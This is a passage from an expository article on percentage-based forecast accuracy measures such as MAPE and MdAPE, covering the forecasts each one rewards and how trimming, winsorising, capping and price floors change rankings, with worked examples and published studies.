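*MacroLens* also shows how the median can hide very large errors. When a second version of the task withheld eleven financial ratios from the methods, GPT-5.1's MdAPE improved from 73.22% to 66.23%, but its root mean squared error rose from about $24 billion to $16.5 trillion. A single valuation wrong by about $600 trillion would be enough to cause this. Trirat and colleagues conclude that their median score is "necessary but not sufficient" and report other scores beside it. They also cap each APE at 1,000% before averaging, but a cap that high does not change the medians here.

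A MAPE above 100% can reflect a flaw in the metric rather than poor forecasts. P and Q both have MAPEs of about 349%, even though their forecasts for the eight ordinary items are reasonable. Predicting zero for all eleven items would beat them both, with a MAPE of 100%. By MdAPE, predicting zero is clearly worse than both. The median has this advantage only while near-zero items are in the minority.

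### The case for the median

The best-known argument for the MdAPE comes from Armstrong and Collopy, who compared six scores on 90 annual and 101 quarterly series from the M-competition. They used each score to rank 11 forecasting methods on the annual series and 13 on the quarterly ones. Three of the scores use relative errors, which compare a method with the naive forecast. One of these, "Percent Better", is the share of series on which the method beats the naive forecast. The other two are the geometric mean and the median of the method's absolute error divided by the naive forecast's, with each ratio limited to between 0.01 and 10.

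To test reliability, Armstrong and Collopy split the series into five subsamples and measured how well each score's rankings of the methods agreed across subsamples. To test validity, they averaged the rankings from all six scores into a consensus and measured how closely each score's rankings agreed with it. The table below gives both results as average rank correlations. The other three columns are the researchers' own judgments.

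| Score | Reliability | Agreement with consensus | Protection against outliers | Sensitivity to small changes | Relationship to decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root mean squared error | 0.20 | 0.62 | Poor | Good | Good |
| Percent Better | 0.70 | 0.69 | Good | Poor | Poor |
| MAPE | 0.50 | 0.90 | Poor | Good | Fair |
| MdAPE | 0.40 | 0.89 | Good | Poor | Fair |
| Geometric mean relative error | 0.53 | 0.89 | Fair | Good | Poor |
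| Median relative error | 0.58 | 0.88 | Good | Poor | Poor |

The MdAPE was less reliable than the MAPE, which surprised Armstrong and Collopy. They calculated that, for annual forecasts one year ahead, the MdAPE would need 55 series to match the statistical significance that Percent Better reaches with 18. The MAPE would need 49, and the median relative error 19. They therefore recommended the median relative error for choosing between methods when there are few series. With many series, reliability matters less, and they preferred the MdAPE because it is more relevant to decisions. They advised against using medians to tune a single model because a median often stays the same when a small adjustment improves the forecasts.

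The high agreement with the consensus is weaker evidence than it looks because the consensus included the MdAPE's own ranking. Comparison with relative errors gives better evidence. On all 90 annual series, the MdAPE's ranking had correlations of 0.97 and 0.96 with the rankings by geometric mean and median relative error, compared with 0.79 and 0.70 for the MAPE's ranking. Relative errors do not involve dividing by the actual, so these correlations suggest that the median removed much of the distortion that percentages can cause.

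The study did not vary the number of near-zero actuals, so it does not show that the MdAPE works well when there are many. They were probably rare, because otherwise the MAPE would be unlikely to have been more reliable than the MdAPE. All the series had a meaningful zero, and all the methods forecast a series from its own past values. Armstrong and Collopy also excluded applications where large errors are the main concern, such as floods, power shortages and the cash flow of a financially weak company.

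Price forecasters still use the median in a more limited role. *Reconstructing Missing Mandi Prices in North-East India with Regional Factors* (2026), a study of prices at Indian agricultural markets, uses the MAPE as its main score. It adds the MdAPE and a logarithmic error because small denominators can distort percentages even when every price is positive. A large gap between the MAPE and the MdAPE indicates that a few forecasts have very large percentage errors.

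The recommendation suits comparisons over many series when the typical error matters more than the worst one and few actuals are near zero. If 5% of actuals are near zero, the median moves only from the 50th to the 52.6th percentile of the APEs for the other actuals. This shift can reverse the ranking of two forecasters only if the one with the lower APE at the 50th percentile has the higher APE at the 52.6th.

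## What forecast each percentage score rewards

A score can also influence what forecasters submit. Suppose a forecaster thinks an item will cost 10, 20 or 40, each with a probability of one-third, but has to submit a single number. A forecast of 20, the median, has the lowest expected absolute error. But a forecast of 10 has the lowest expected APE, because its possible APEs of 0%, 50% and 75% average 42%. The average is 50% for a forecast of 20 and 133% for a forecast of 40. Dividing by the forecast instead of the actual reverses the ranking, so that 40 has the lowest expected error (42%) and 10 the highest (133%).

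### Low forecasts for the MAPE, high ones for its rival

Gneiting gives the general rule for positive quantities. Let f(y) be the probability density that the forecaster assigns to an actual of y. The expected APE of a forecast x is then

∫ |x − y| × f(y)/y dy.

The expected APE is the expected absolute error with each outcome y weighted by 1/y. Since the median minimises the expected absolute error, the forecast with the lowest expected APE is the median of a reweighted distribution, whose density is proportional to f(y)/y. Low outcomes get more weight, so this forecast is too low if the aim is to predict the ordinary median. In the three-price example, the weights are 1/10, 1/20 and 1/40, so the price of 10 has four-sevenths of the total weight.

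When the denominator is the forecast x rather than the actual value y, the error |x − y|/x equals y × |1/x − 1/y|. This is the absolute error between the reciprocals, weighted by y. The forecast that minimizes the expected error is therefore the median of a density proportional to y × f(y), which is too high.

The effect can be very large when actuals can be near zero. If prices are spread evenly between 0.01 and 100, the median is about 50, but a forecast of 1 has the lowest expected APE, at 98%. A forecast of 50 has an expected APE of 391%.

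Gneiting uses 100,000 simulated daily values of a volatile asset, whose long-run average is 1, to demonstrate the problem. The "statistician" knows how volatile the asset is each day and predicts its true expected value. The "optimist" always predicts 5 and the "pessimist" always predicts 0.05. The table gives their average scores, with percentage errors as plain numbers, so 1 means 100%.

| Forecaster | Absolute error | APE | Error divided by forecast |
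|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 0.97 | 258,000 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 4.35 | 1,396,000 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist | 0.96 | 14,000 | 19.24 |

The statistician knows far more than the other two but does not have the best average on any of these scores. Gneiting then adds a forecaster who has the statistician's knowledge and also knows in advance which score will be used. This forecaster beats all three on every score, with averages of 0.86, 1.00 and 0.75. It gets the average APE of 1.00 by predicting one ten-billionth every day.

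The eleven prices show the same incentive. P's forecasts were all too high, so some reduction would improve them. But if P multiplied all its forecasts by the same number, 0.04 would minimise its MAPE. P would then predict 3.52 for the item that cost 80 and 5.20 for the one that cost 100, and its MAPE would fall from 348.9% to 82.0%.

### The MdAPE rewards aiming at a cluster

Gneiting's rule applies to scores that average the errors, so the MdAPE needs a separate derivation. Suppose a forecaster faces many items with the same uncertainty and gives the same forecast x for each. For any c below 1, the APE is at most c when the actual lies between

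x/(1 + c) and x/(1 − c).

The MdAPE is the value of c for which this interval contains half the probability. The best forecast is the x that minimizes this c.

The upper end of the interval is always (1 + c)/(1 − c) times the lower end. The forecaster therefore needs the interval containing half the probability that has the smallest ratio of upper end to lower end. If that interval runs from a to b, the best forecast is 2ab/(a + b) and its MdAPE is (b − a)/(b + a).

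This forecast can be too low or too high. If prices are spread evenly between 0 and 100, the best interval runs from 50 to 100, since any other interval containing half the prices has a larger ratio of upper to lower limit. The best forecast is then 66.7, with an MdAPE of 33.3%, compared with 41.4% for the true median of 50.

When items differ in how uncertain they are, the MdAPE rewards getting as many APEs as possible below the overall median. Suppose this median is 20%, and one item has a 40% chance of a clearance price between 9 and 10. Otherwise, its price is equally likely to be anywhere from 10 to 100. The item's median price is 25, but a forecast of 25 has only a 7% chance of coming within 20% of the actual price. A forecast of 10.8 has a 42% chance because it covers the whole clearance range. This forecast will often be far too low, but the MdAPE does not depend on how large those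 misses are.

The incentive happens to be sensible for P, which tends to forecast too high. The single multiplier that minimises its MdAPE on the eleven prices is about 0.85, which corrects this tendency and lowers the MdAPE from 30% to 11%.

### One distribution, five forecasts

A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve, allows an exact comparison. It is a common model for prices because it excludes negative values and has a long upper tail. If the logarithm has a mean μ of 0 and a standard deviation σ of 1, the quantity's median is 1 and its mean is e^0.5, or about 1.65.

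Multiplying this density by 1/y gives another lognormal density, with μ lowered by σ². The best forecast for the MAPE is therefore e^−1, or 0.37. Multiplying by y raises μ by σ², so the best forecast is e, or 2.72, when the error is divided by the forecast. For the MdAPE, the interval with the smallest ratio between its endpoints is the shortest on the logarithmic scale. The middle half of a bell curve lies within 0.6745 standard deviations of its centre, so the interval runs from e^−0.6745 to e^0.6745, or 0.51 to 1.96. The formula then gives 1/cosh(0.6745), or 0.81.

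| Forecast | Description | Expected APE | Expected error divided by forecast | MdAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.37 | Best for MAPE | 68% | 360% | 69% |
| 0.81 | Best for MdAPE | 93% | 141% | 59% |
| 1.00 | Median | 113% | 113% | 60% |
| 1.65 | Mean | 197% | 77% | 76% |
| 2.72 | Best when dividing by the forecast | 360% | 68% | 172% |

The forecast that minimizes the MAPE falls below the actual 84% of the time. Reporting the true median gives an expected APE of 113%, worse than the 100% from always predicting zero. The penalty for reporting the median is much smaller under the MdAPE, where it scores only about one percentage point worse than the best forecast.

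In *What Is the Best Point Forecast?*, Rostami-Tabar (2026) plots a similar example in which the best forecasts are about 4.5 for squared error, 2.5 for absolute error and 1 for the MAPE. He describes the MAPE forecast as close to the mode, the peak of the density. For a lognormal distribution, it is exactly the mode.

Forecasts that minimise the MAPE for individual products also do not add up to the forecast that minimises it for their total. *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* (2022) considers two products whose demands each follow a skewed (gamma) distribution with a mean of 2. The best forecast for the MAPE is 0.69 for each product, and the two forecasts sum to 1.39. If the demands are independent, the best forecast for their total is 2.67. Mean forecasts do not have this problem, because the mean of a total is always the sum of the means.

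The bias grows with the forecaster's uncertainty. In the lognormal case, the best forecast for the MAPE is the median multiplied by e^(−σ²). When σ is 0.1, this forecast is only 1% below the median and lowers the expected APE from 8.01% to 7.97%. When σ is 0.5, it is 22% below the median and lowers the expected APE from 43% to 38%.

### Does the MAPE penalise high or low forecasts more?

Forecasters have argued for decades about whether the MAPE treats high and low forecasts equally, partly because they compare different things. If the actual is 100, forecasts of 90 and 110 both have an APE of 10%. Paul Goodwin and Richard Lawton pointed out in 1999 that the MAPE is symmetric in this sense. But Armstrong and Collopy conclude that it penalises high forecasts more heavily, because only high forecasts can have errors above 100%.

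In 1993 Makridakis reached the same conclusion by swapping the forecast and the actual. A forecast of 100 for an actual of 150 has the same absolute error, 50, as a forecast of 150 for an actual of 100, but the APE is 33% in the first case and 50% in the second.

Hyndman and Koehler wrongly stated in their 2006 paper that positive errors receive the heavier penalty. They defined error as the actual minus the forecast, so a positive error means the forecast was too low. Hyndman later corrected this in *Errors on percentage errors*, a post on his blog Hyndsight, where he explained that the heavier penalty falls on negative errors, when the forecast is too high. He thinks he and Koehler were probably picturing a forecast that was too high as a positive error. He also doubts that the debate over symmetry is useful, since whether symmetry matters depends on the problem.

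Forecasters choose a forecast before knowing the actual, so it is useful to compare different actuals for the same forecast. If the forecast is 100, an actual of 50 gives an APE of 100% and an actual of 150 gives 33%. Lowering the forecast can therefore improve the score, even though APE counts errors 10% above and 10% below a given actual equally. *Errors on Percentage Errors* (Hyndman, 2025) revisits the history of the dispute in a special feature of *Foresight*. In his introduction to the feature, the journal's editor, Mike Gilliland, noted that the asymmetry may give forecasters an incentive to forecast low.

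### A ranking that asymmetry probably did not change

Researchers sometimes blame asymmetry when the MAPE disagrees with another score. Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026) do so in *Foundation or Formula?*, which tests TimesFM-3, a neural network that Google released in August 2026 to forecast series it was not trained on. They generated 7,200 series of 24, 48, 96 or 200 past values from nine known processes and had each method forecast the next twelve.

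One process had a seasonal cycle of twelve periods. The methods compared included the seasonal naive method, which repeats the value from one cycle earlier, and automatic ARIMA, which selects a statistical model based on the series' past values and errors. The table shows each method's MAPEs and MASEs. MASE divides the mean absolute error by the naive method's average error on past data. The last column is the unweighted average of the four MASEs.

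| Method | MAPE | MASE, 24 values | MASE, 48 values | MASE, 96 values | MASE, 200 values | Average MASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal naive | 2.36% | 1.029 | 1.021 | 1.005 | 1.053 | 1.027 |
| TimesFM-3 | 2.80% | 1.321 | 1.295 | 1.124 | 1.161 | 1.225 |
| Automatic ARIMA | 2.86% | 2.284 | 1.014 | 0.886 | 0.886 | 1.268 |

The seasonal naive method ranks first by MAPE, while automatic ARIMA ranks first by MASE for series with at least 48 values. Ebrahim and colleagues write that the MAPE's asymmetry is enough to change the ranking. They do not test this explanation, and their results suggest a simpler one.

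They report one MAPE per process, apparently averaged over all four lengths, but a separate MASE for each length. Automatic ARIMA did very badly on the shortest series, where it never selected a seasonal model, and this raises its average. When the MASE is also averaged over the four lengths, it ranks the three methods in the same order as the MAPE, and the other three methods in the main comparison also keep the same ranks.

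Asymmetry is also too small here to explain the difference. The series had a level of about 100, so typical errors were only a few percent. A forecast of 103 for an actual of 100 has an APE of 3%, while a forecast of 100 for an actual of 103 has an APE of 2.9%. The seasonal naive method's MAPE was 18% lower than automatic ARIMA's, a far larger gap.

The other processes provide little support for the asymmetry explanation either. The MAPE was undefined for one process because every series contained a zero. In seven of the remaining eight, the same method had both the lowest MAPE and the lowest average MASE. The exception is a process with a trend, where the MASEs of the two winners differ by only about 1%, probably too little to distinguish from chance. Ebrahim and colleagues could test their explanation directly by reporting the MAPE for each length and checking whether automatic ARIMA tended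 to forecast too high.

### Announcing the score in advance

Gneiting concludes that anyone requesting point forecasts should either announce the score beforehand or name the target, such as the mean or median, and use a score that rewards it. Stephan Kolassa applied this reasoning to M4, a later M-competition with 100,000 time series. In *Why the “best” point forecast depends on the error or accuracy measure* (2020), he argues that forecasters should usually submit different numbers for different scores. They can do this only if they know the score or the target before submitting.

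In practice, forecasters may not optimise so finely. *On the selection of forecasting accuracy measures* (2021), a large empirical study, provides some evidence for this. It found only small discrepancies in how different scores rank forecasting methods on average, especially between scores of the same type, such as two percentage scores. The lognormal calculation also supports this view when forecasts are accurate, since a gain of 0.04 percentage points is hardly worth pursuing.

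Some forecasters match their methods to the score. Petropoulos and Makridakis (2020) report in *The M4 competition* that the winners on weekly data, Sarah Darin and Eric Stellwagen of the software company Business Forecast Systems, used a performance indicator that matched the competition's error measure. They also reviewed and revised doubtful forecasts, so it is unclear how much the matching contributed to their win.

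A score can also favour low forecasts when nobody is trying to exploit it. R-bloggers' *Are you sure you’re precise?* (2019) points out that forecasts chosen by a score take on that score's properties. *A better measure of relative prediction accuracy for model selection* finds that choosing between methods by MAPE systematically favours those that predict too low. In the lognormal example, a forecaster who mistakenly reported half the median would have an expected APE of 71%, far better than the 113% for one who reported the median correctly.

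TimesFM-3 predicts nine deciles, the values that divide its predicted distribution into tenths, and uses the middle one, the median, as its point forecast. Ebrahim and colleagues also tried the average of the nine deciles on series of occasional demand, in which about 70% of the values were zero. The median had the better MASE, at 0.68 to 0.78 depending on the series length, against 0.92 to 1.00 for the average. The average did better on a scaled score based on squared errors, at 0.69 to 0.76 against 0.77 to 0.81 for the median. Both forecasts came from the same predicted distributions, so the differences in score came entirely from the choice of point forecast.

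The reply is therefore reasonable when forecasts are accurate to within a few percent, but not when uncertainty is large or actuals may be near zero. In those cases, announcing the MAPE in advance makes a contest fairer, but it also encourages forecasters to aim low. A price floor, which excludes low-priced items from scoring, creates a different incentive because forecasters can ignore outcomes below it.

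Rostami-Tabar recommends starting with the decision the forecast will inform, then choosing the target and finally the score. For example, a buyer who wants the median price should ask for that and score the answers by absolute error. The MdAPE's target has no familiar name, so an organiser who uses the MdAPE should tell forecasters they will be scored by it.

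## Trimming, winsorising and capping large errors

A few huge percentage errors can largely determine an average, so many analysts delete or limit the largest errors before averaging. To trim a forecaster's errors, the analyst deletes a fixed share of the largest, or of both the largest and the smallest, and averages the rest. To winsorise them, the analyst keeps every error but replaces those beyond a chosen percentile with the value at that percentile. Capping is winsorising with a limit fixed in advance. Under a cap of 1,000%, an APE of 2,400% counts as 1,000%.

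Trimming, winsorising and capping all lower a mean that a few huge errors dominate. Trimming equal numbers of errors from both ends leaves the median unchanged, as does winsorising or capping at limits that do not reach the middle of the list. Trimming k of n errors from the top alone moves the median down to rank (n − k + 1)/2, which is half a place for each error removed. Each near-zero item had moved the median up by half a place, so removing that item's error moves it back.

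The table shows what happens to the two forecasters when the analyst deletes each one's largest APEs.

| Largest errors deleted | MAPE of P | MAPE of Q | MdAPE of P | MdAPE of Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 348.9% | 349.3% | 30% | 20% |
| 1 | 143.8% | 144.3% | 20% | 19% |
| 2 | 59.8% | 60.3% | 10% | 18% |
| 3 | 17.3% | 17.8% | 9% | 17% |
| 4 | 14.0% | 16.8% | 8% | 16% |
| 5 | 10.5% | 15.8% | 7% | 15.5% |

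P has the lower MAPE throughout, but its lead grows from 0.4 to 5.3 percentage points. Q has the lower MdAPE until the analyst deletes a second error.

Trimming three errors from each end reverses the ranking, with a MAPE of 24.6% for P and 20.3% for Q. P loses its three best forecasts, with errors of 4%, 5% and 6%, while Q loses errors of 12%, 14% and 15%, which lowered its mean much less. Trimming more from both ends moves the mean closer to the median, and the median of all eleven errors is lower for Q.

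Winsorising can also change which forecaster ranks first. If the analyst replaces each forecaster's three largest errors with its fourth largest, P's MAPE is 23.5% and Q's is 19.8%. The two made identical forecasts for the three cheapest items, but each of those errors now counts as 40% for P and 25% for Q, because the limit is each forecaster's largest error on the other items.

### Scoring everyone on the same items

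Deleting each forecaster's three largest errors is fair here because they fall on the same three items, the cheapest ones. Deleting five is unfair because it also removes items 4 and 5 for P but items 7 and 10 for Q. The resulting scores of 10.5% and 15.8% therefore cover different items. P's score omits the two ordinary items where its percentage errors were worst, while Q's score still includes them.

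The repair is to delete the same items for everyone, but the result still depends on whose errors determine the list.

| Items deleted for both forecasters | MAPE of P | MAPE of Q |
|---|---|---|
| P's five largest APEs (1, 2, 3, 4, 5) | 10.5% | 17.9% |
| Q's five largest APEs (1, 2, 3, 7, 10) | 20.5% | 15.8% |
| Any item on either list (seven items) | 12.0% | 15.0% |
| The naive forecast's five largest APEs (1, 2, 3, 4, 6) | 15.7% | 18.4% |

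Each forecaster beats the other when the items it forecast worst are removed. Removing every item on either list treats the two equally but leaves only four items, and with twenty forecasters it might leave none. The naive forecast's errors are a better basis for trimming because no competitor can influence them. An analyst can also choose which items to remove by their actual price, without looking at any errors.

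### A common cap

A cap keeps every item and treats identical errors the same way. With a cap of 1,000%, the MAPE is 221.6% for P and 222.0% for Q. With a cap of 100%, it is 39.8% for P and 40.2% for Q. P ranks first under both caps, as it does without one, but the cheapest items still account for 94% of its score under the higher cap and 68% under the lower one.

The level of the cap also affects which forecast is best. Suppose prices are spread evenly between 0 and 100, and write the cap as a plain number C of at least 1, so that 1 means 100%. The expected capped APE of a forecast x is then

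1 − x/100 + (x/100) × [ln(1 + C) − ln(100/x)],

which is lowest at x = 100/(1 + C). A cap of 1,000% makes 9.1 the best forecast, with an expected score of 91%, while the true median of 50 scores 135%. A cap of 100% makes 50 the best forecast.

That exact match with the median depends on prices being evenly spread. But a 100% cap removes the reward for predicting zero under any distribution, because zero then always gets the worst possible score. The drawback is that any forecast more than double the actual also gets the worst score, so predicting 25 for an item that costs 10 scores no better than predicting 25,000.

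### Did the experts improve the forecasts?

Trimming mattered in a study of managers' adjustments to statistical demand forecasts. Many companies use software to forecast demand for each product, and managers then adjust the forecasts using what they know about things like promotions and customers. Davydenko and Fildes (2013), in *Measuring forecasting accuracy*, asked whether such adjustments helped at a large European supplier of household and personal care products. Their data covered 6,882 monthly forecasts for 412 products from March 2004 to July 2007. Experts had adjusted 4,779 of the forecasts, raising 71% of those and lowering 29%.

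The table compares the statistical forecasts with their adjusted versions. The last column shows the measure that Davydenko and Fildes propose, which takes the ratio of the adjusted forecast's mean absolute error to the statistical forecast's for each product and averages these ratios across products. A value below 1 means the adjustments improved accuracy.

| Adjustments | MAPE | MAPE, 2% trimmed | MdAPE | Ratio measure |
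|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upward | 38.85% → 61.54% | 30.98% → 40.56% | 25.48% → 20.65% | 1.00 → 0.96 |
| Downward | 70.45% → 45.13% | 48.71% → 30.12% | 23.90% → 17.27% | 1.00 → 0.71 |
| All | 47.88% → 56.85% | 34.51% → 37.22% | 24.98% → 19.98% | 1.00 → 0.90 |

The downward adjustments improved accuracy on every measure. Results for the upward adjustments differ between measures, and because these adjustments were more numerous, the overall results differ too. Across all adjustments, the MdAPE shows a clear improvement, the trimmed MAPE shows a deterioration, and the ratio measure shows errors 10% smaller on average.

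Upward adjustments lowered the median error by almost 5 percentage points but raised the trimmed mean by almost 10, so they must have made some errors above the median much larger. Like P's forecasts for the ordinary items, the adjusted forecasts were usually close and occasionally far off. Upward adjustments improved the forecast in only 53.5% of cases, compared with 66.1% for downward ones. They were also larger, typically raising the forecast by about 51%, while downward adjustments typically lowered it by about 25%.

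Percentages make failed upward adjustments look worse still. If an expert raises a forecast from 100 to 150, a correct adjustment removes an error of 33%, but a mistaken one adds an error of 50%. The bias reverses for a cut from 100 to 50, where a correct adjustment removes an error of 100% and a mistaken one adds 50%. Davydenko and Fildes found this pattern in the data. The improvement from upward adjustments tended to increase with actual demand (average rank correlation 0.47), while the improvement from downward adjustments tended to decrease (−0.44).

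Trimming 2% of the errors cannot correct a bias that also affects ordinary errors. It narrowed the gap between the statistical and adjusted forecasts from 9 percentage points to less than 3, but did not change which scored better. On another measure, which divides each product's mean absolute error by its average demand, 5% trimming changed the adjustments from slightly harmful to slightly helpful. The untrimmed averages were 0.36 for the statistical forecasts and 0.37 for the adjusted ones, and the trimmed averages were 0.33 and 0.31.

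When Davydenko and Fildes trimmed the ratio measure by 5%, it only fell from 0.90 to 0.89. This stability is a good reason to trust it more than the trimmed percentages. The ratio measure also suits a company whose costs rise in proportion to its forecast error in units, as they assume. A company that can absorb small errors but is badly hurt by large ones should still worry about the upward adjustments, since they improved accuracy by only 4% on the ratio measure.

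### There is no natural amount to trim

Davydenko and Fildes took their 2% trimming level from an earlier study of such adjustments, and they call the choice subjective. They considered 5% but concluded it would distort the average too much. When errors have a long upper tail, the trimmed mean estimates a value below the true mean, and the gap depends on the share trimmed and the number of observations.

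For the evenly spread prices starting at 0.01, with every forecast at 50, deleting the largest 1% of errors lowers the expected APE from 391% to 163%. Deleting 2% lowers it to 131%, 5% to 90% and 10% to 62%. The score never settles at a level that an analyst could call correct. Small samples add another problem, because 2% of 40 forecasts is less than one. A program that rounds down therefore deletes nothing, and the resulting MAPE is not comparable with a 2% trimmed MAPE from 4,000 forecasts.

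A fixed share can also be too small for the data. If near-zero electricity prices had been as common in Germany as negative ones, trimming the largest 2% of errors could have removed nearly all the inflated errors in the first quarter of 2026 but would have left more than four-fifths of those in the second.

Trimming can also change the ranking of forecasting methods. Chen, Twycross and Garibaldi, in *A new accuracy measure based on bounded relative error*, rescored 22 methods from the M3 competition, plus the naive forecast, on 3,003 series. Without trimming, ForcX had the lowest MAPE, at 14.81%, just ahead of Theta at 14.85%. After a 3% trim, Theta was first at 10.49% and ForcX third at 10.80%. The change at the top matters little because the two were almost level before the trim. The Winter method, a form of exponential smoothing with a seasonal pattern, rose from 22nd to 15th, evidently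 because a few very large errors had raised its MAPE more than its rivals'.

### Limits that researchers have used

Armstrong and Collopy limited relative errors to between 0.01 and 10. They needed both limits because one of their scores was a geometric mean of these ratios, which a single zero would make zero and a single infinite ratio would make infinite. A ratio is infinite whenever the naive forecast is exactly right and the other method's forecast is not.

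The limits affected few observations. Only 2.1% of the ratios for one-year-ahead forecasts and 4.1% for one-quarter-ahead forecasts fell outside them. When Armstrong and Collopy summed the errors over all forecast periods before taking the ratio, these shares fell to 0.3% for annual series and 0.7% for quarterly series. Summing first prevents most of the extreme ratios because a sum of several errors is rarely close to zero.

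*MacroLens*, the benchmark of company valuations, caps each error at 1,000%, so with 1,324 companies, a single valuation can add at most 0.76 percentage points to the MAPE. A method that is wildly wrong about a tenth of the companies can still have a MAPE above 100%, which is reasonable because errors that common are part of how the method performs.

*Deep Learning vs. Statistical Models for Multi-Horizon Price Forecasting of Second-Hand Electronics* (Buczyński, Woźniak and colleagues, October 2026) compares eleven forecasting methods over periods from one day to a year. It uses daily price series for 357 products, mostly smartphones and laptops, built from about 11.8 million listings on Polish marketplaces. Alongside the ordinary MAPE, it reports a version that winsorises the lowest and highest 10% of the APEs, because one listing matched to the wrong product can produce an extreme price.

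The results for two neural networks, N-BEATS and N-HiTS, and for Theta, the most accurate statistical method over a year, are below.

| Forecast period | Method | MAPE | Winsorised MAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | N-BEATS | 3.33% | 2.73% |
| 30 days | N-HiTS | 3.35% | 2.69% |
| 365 days | N-BEATS | 8.51% | 7.39% |
| 365 days | Theta | 14.94% | 13.12% |

Winsorising reversed the order of N-HiTS and N-BEATS over 30 days. N-HiTS also had the higher root mean squared error, so its largest errors were probably worse than those of N-BEATS, and winsorising reduced some of that difference. The order also reversed when Buczyński and colleagues scored only the forecast for the 30th day. Neither difference is large enough to matter to a business. Over a year, N-BEATS had little more than half of Theta's MAPE, and winsorising did not change their order.

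Near-zero prices cannot have caused any of this, because the researchers had already excluded listings below 300 złoty. They had also removed prices far from the recent average, which deals with mismatched listings more directly than limiting the forecast errors does. Winsorising does little harm here because the 90th percentile of the APEs is also reported, which shows how bad the poorer forecasts were. Over a year, that percentile was 18% for N-BEATS and 36% for Theta.

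### Are company analysts too optimistic?

Financial analysts forecast companies' quarterly earnings per share, and researchers have long debated whether these forecasts are too high. Researchers usually subtract the forecast from the actual earnings and express the difference as a percentage of the share price, rather than of the actual earnings. A negative error therefore means that the analysts were too optimistic. A low share price inflates these errors just as a low actual inflates an APE.

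Abarbanell and Lehavy (2003), in *Biased forecasts or biased earnings?*, examined 33,548 such errors from 1985 to 1998 and found that the apparent bias depended on the summary statistic. The mean of −0.126 suggests optimism, the median of zero suggests no bias, and the split of 48% positive to only 40% negative errors suggests pessimism.

This contradiction arises because large errors were mostly negative and small errors were mostly positive. The 5th percentile was −1.333 and the 95th only 0.684. Among errors larger than 1 in absolute value, there were 2.5 negative errors for each positive one. Among those no larger than 0.1 in absolute value, there were 1.63 positive errors for each negative one.

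Trimming removes the first feature and leaves the second. When Abarbanell and Lehavy deleted errors below the 10th percentile and above the 90th, the mean of the remaining errors was close to zero. Deleting only the lowest 3% had a similar effect. Other researchers' rules had varied widely. One study excluded errors of $10 per share or more, another excluded those above 25 cents, and a third excluded those above 10% of the share price. These rules remove more negative errors than positive ones, even though they apply equally to both. Abarbanell and Lehavy warn that a researcher who applies them may discover a "new" pessimism that the deletions helped to create.

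Cohen and Lys (2003), in *A Note on Analysts’ Earnings Forecast Errors Distribution*, replied using 29,285 errors collected in a similar way. In their data, 2.1% of the errors lay more than three standard deviations below the mean, about fifteen times the share in a normal distribution. These errors averaged −4.016 and contributed about −0.085 to the overall mean of −0.0875, so they accounted for almost all of the apparent optimism.

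The two teams largely agree on these facts but draw different conclusions. Cohen and Lys argue that a forecast is unbiased if its expected error is zero, so under the usual squared-error loss a negative mean error is evidence of optimism, even if only a few observations produce it. They say the median would be the right test only if analysts were trying to predict the median, and add that many of the positive errors are too small to matter economically. Abarbanell and Lehavy reply, in effect, that most theories of optimism describe a general tendency among analysts, and that a mean that depends on so few cases is poor evidence of that tendency.

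Cohen and Lys also object to selecting observations by their outcomes, including through the routine winsorising at the 1st and 99th percentiles that Abarbanell and Lehavy applied. Such selection can make results look more certain than they are and create relationships that do not exist. They cite simulations by Kothari, Sabino and Zach in which share prices were correct by construction. Deleting the top and bottom 1% to 2% of observations made researchers likely to conclude that the market was inefficient.

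Their own simulation shows a related danger. They generated 35,000 pairs of values with the same weak relationship throughout and an overall correlation of 0.148. When they sorted the pairs by outcome into ten equal groups, the correlation was about 0.06 in the highest and lowest groups and no more than 0.02 in the others. An analyst who saw only the grouped results would wrongly conclude that the extremes were responsible for the relationship.

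This matters because Abarbanell and Lehavy had used such groups to argue that extreme errors explain why an analyst error in one quarter tends to be followed by a similar one in the next. When Cohen and Lys instead removed 1,322 unusually influential observations, the ordinary correlation between consecutive errors rose from 0.242 to 0.307 and the rank correlation from 0.235 to 0.248. Cohen and Lys have the better evidence on this point. Errors also repeat outside the tail, although the negative mean comes largely from the tail.

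Researchers are still studying what causes the pattern. Abarbanell and Lehavy linked both features to companies' accounting adjustments, including large write-downs that analysts had not anticipated. Barth, Landsman and colleagues (2024), in *Are Analyst Forecast Errors Really Kinky?*, instead attribute about 66% of the excess small positive errors to strategic behaviour by analysts. If the largest errors often reflect real write-downs, deleting them removes the cases where investors most needed a warning.

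### When to delete an error

Recording errors are the clearest case for deletion. The earnings database used the code 999 where a forecast was missing, and a program that reads this as a forecast of $999 per share produces a meaningless error. Cohen and Lys recommend removing such codes directly. Filtering on the code removes all of them and keeps real forecast errors, whereas trimming removes the largest errors whatever their cause.

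It is also reasonable to remove errors that are large only because the denominator is small. Cohen and Lys found that 2.1% of errors fell in the extreme lower tail when they divided by the share price, 1.6% when they did not divide and 0.9% when they divided by the size of the forecast. Dividing by price therefore exaggerates a tail that already exists. They suggest deleting observations with very low share prices or choosing another denominator.

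Absolute errors help to separate such artefacts from real failures. In the example, the three largest APEs come from misses of 0.48, 0.45 and 0.40, which are smaller than either forecaster's miss on any other item. Deleting them loses almost no information about large misses. The five-error trim also deletes Q's largest miss, a forecast of 100 for item 10, which cost 80.

Trimming does most harm when a forecaster's main weakness is rare, large failures. Forecasters who know that the largest 5% of errors will be dropped can be wrong by a factor of a thousand on one item in twenty without hurting their score. In one *MacroLens* test of share-price forecasts, a single case produced 99.6% of GPT-5.1's total squared error. Trirat and colleagues report that limiting each method's squared errors to its own 99th percentile reduced the model's mean squared error from 3.71 million to 3,504. The lower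 figure better describes the model's usual performance, but someone who trades on every forecast would also have traded on the one with the extreme error.

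## Leaving out low-price observations

A price floor removes low-priced items regardless of the size of their errors. For example, a floor of 1 keeps only items priced at 1 or more. Each item has several prices, so the analyst has to decide which one to compare with the floor. A realised-price floor drops an item if its actual price is below the floor, while a forecast-price floor drops it if its forecast price is. A prior-price floor uses a price known before anyone made a forecast, such as the last observed price.

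In the example, a floor of 1 removes items 1, 2 and 3 whichever price the analyst uses, because their actual, forecast and last observed prices are all below 1. The choice of price matters when a price can cross the floor between the forecast and the outcome, or when forecasters know the rule and exploit it.

### Dropping items by their realised price

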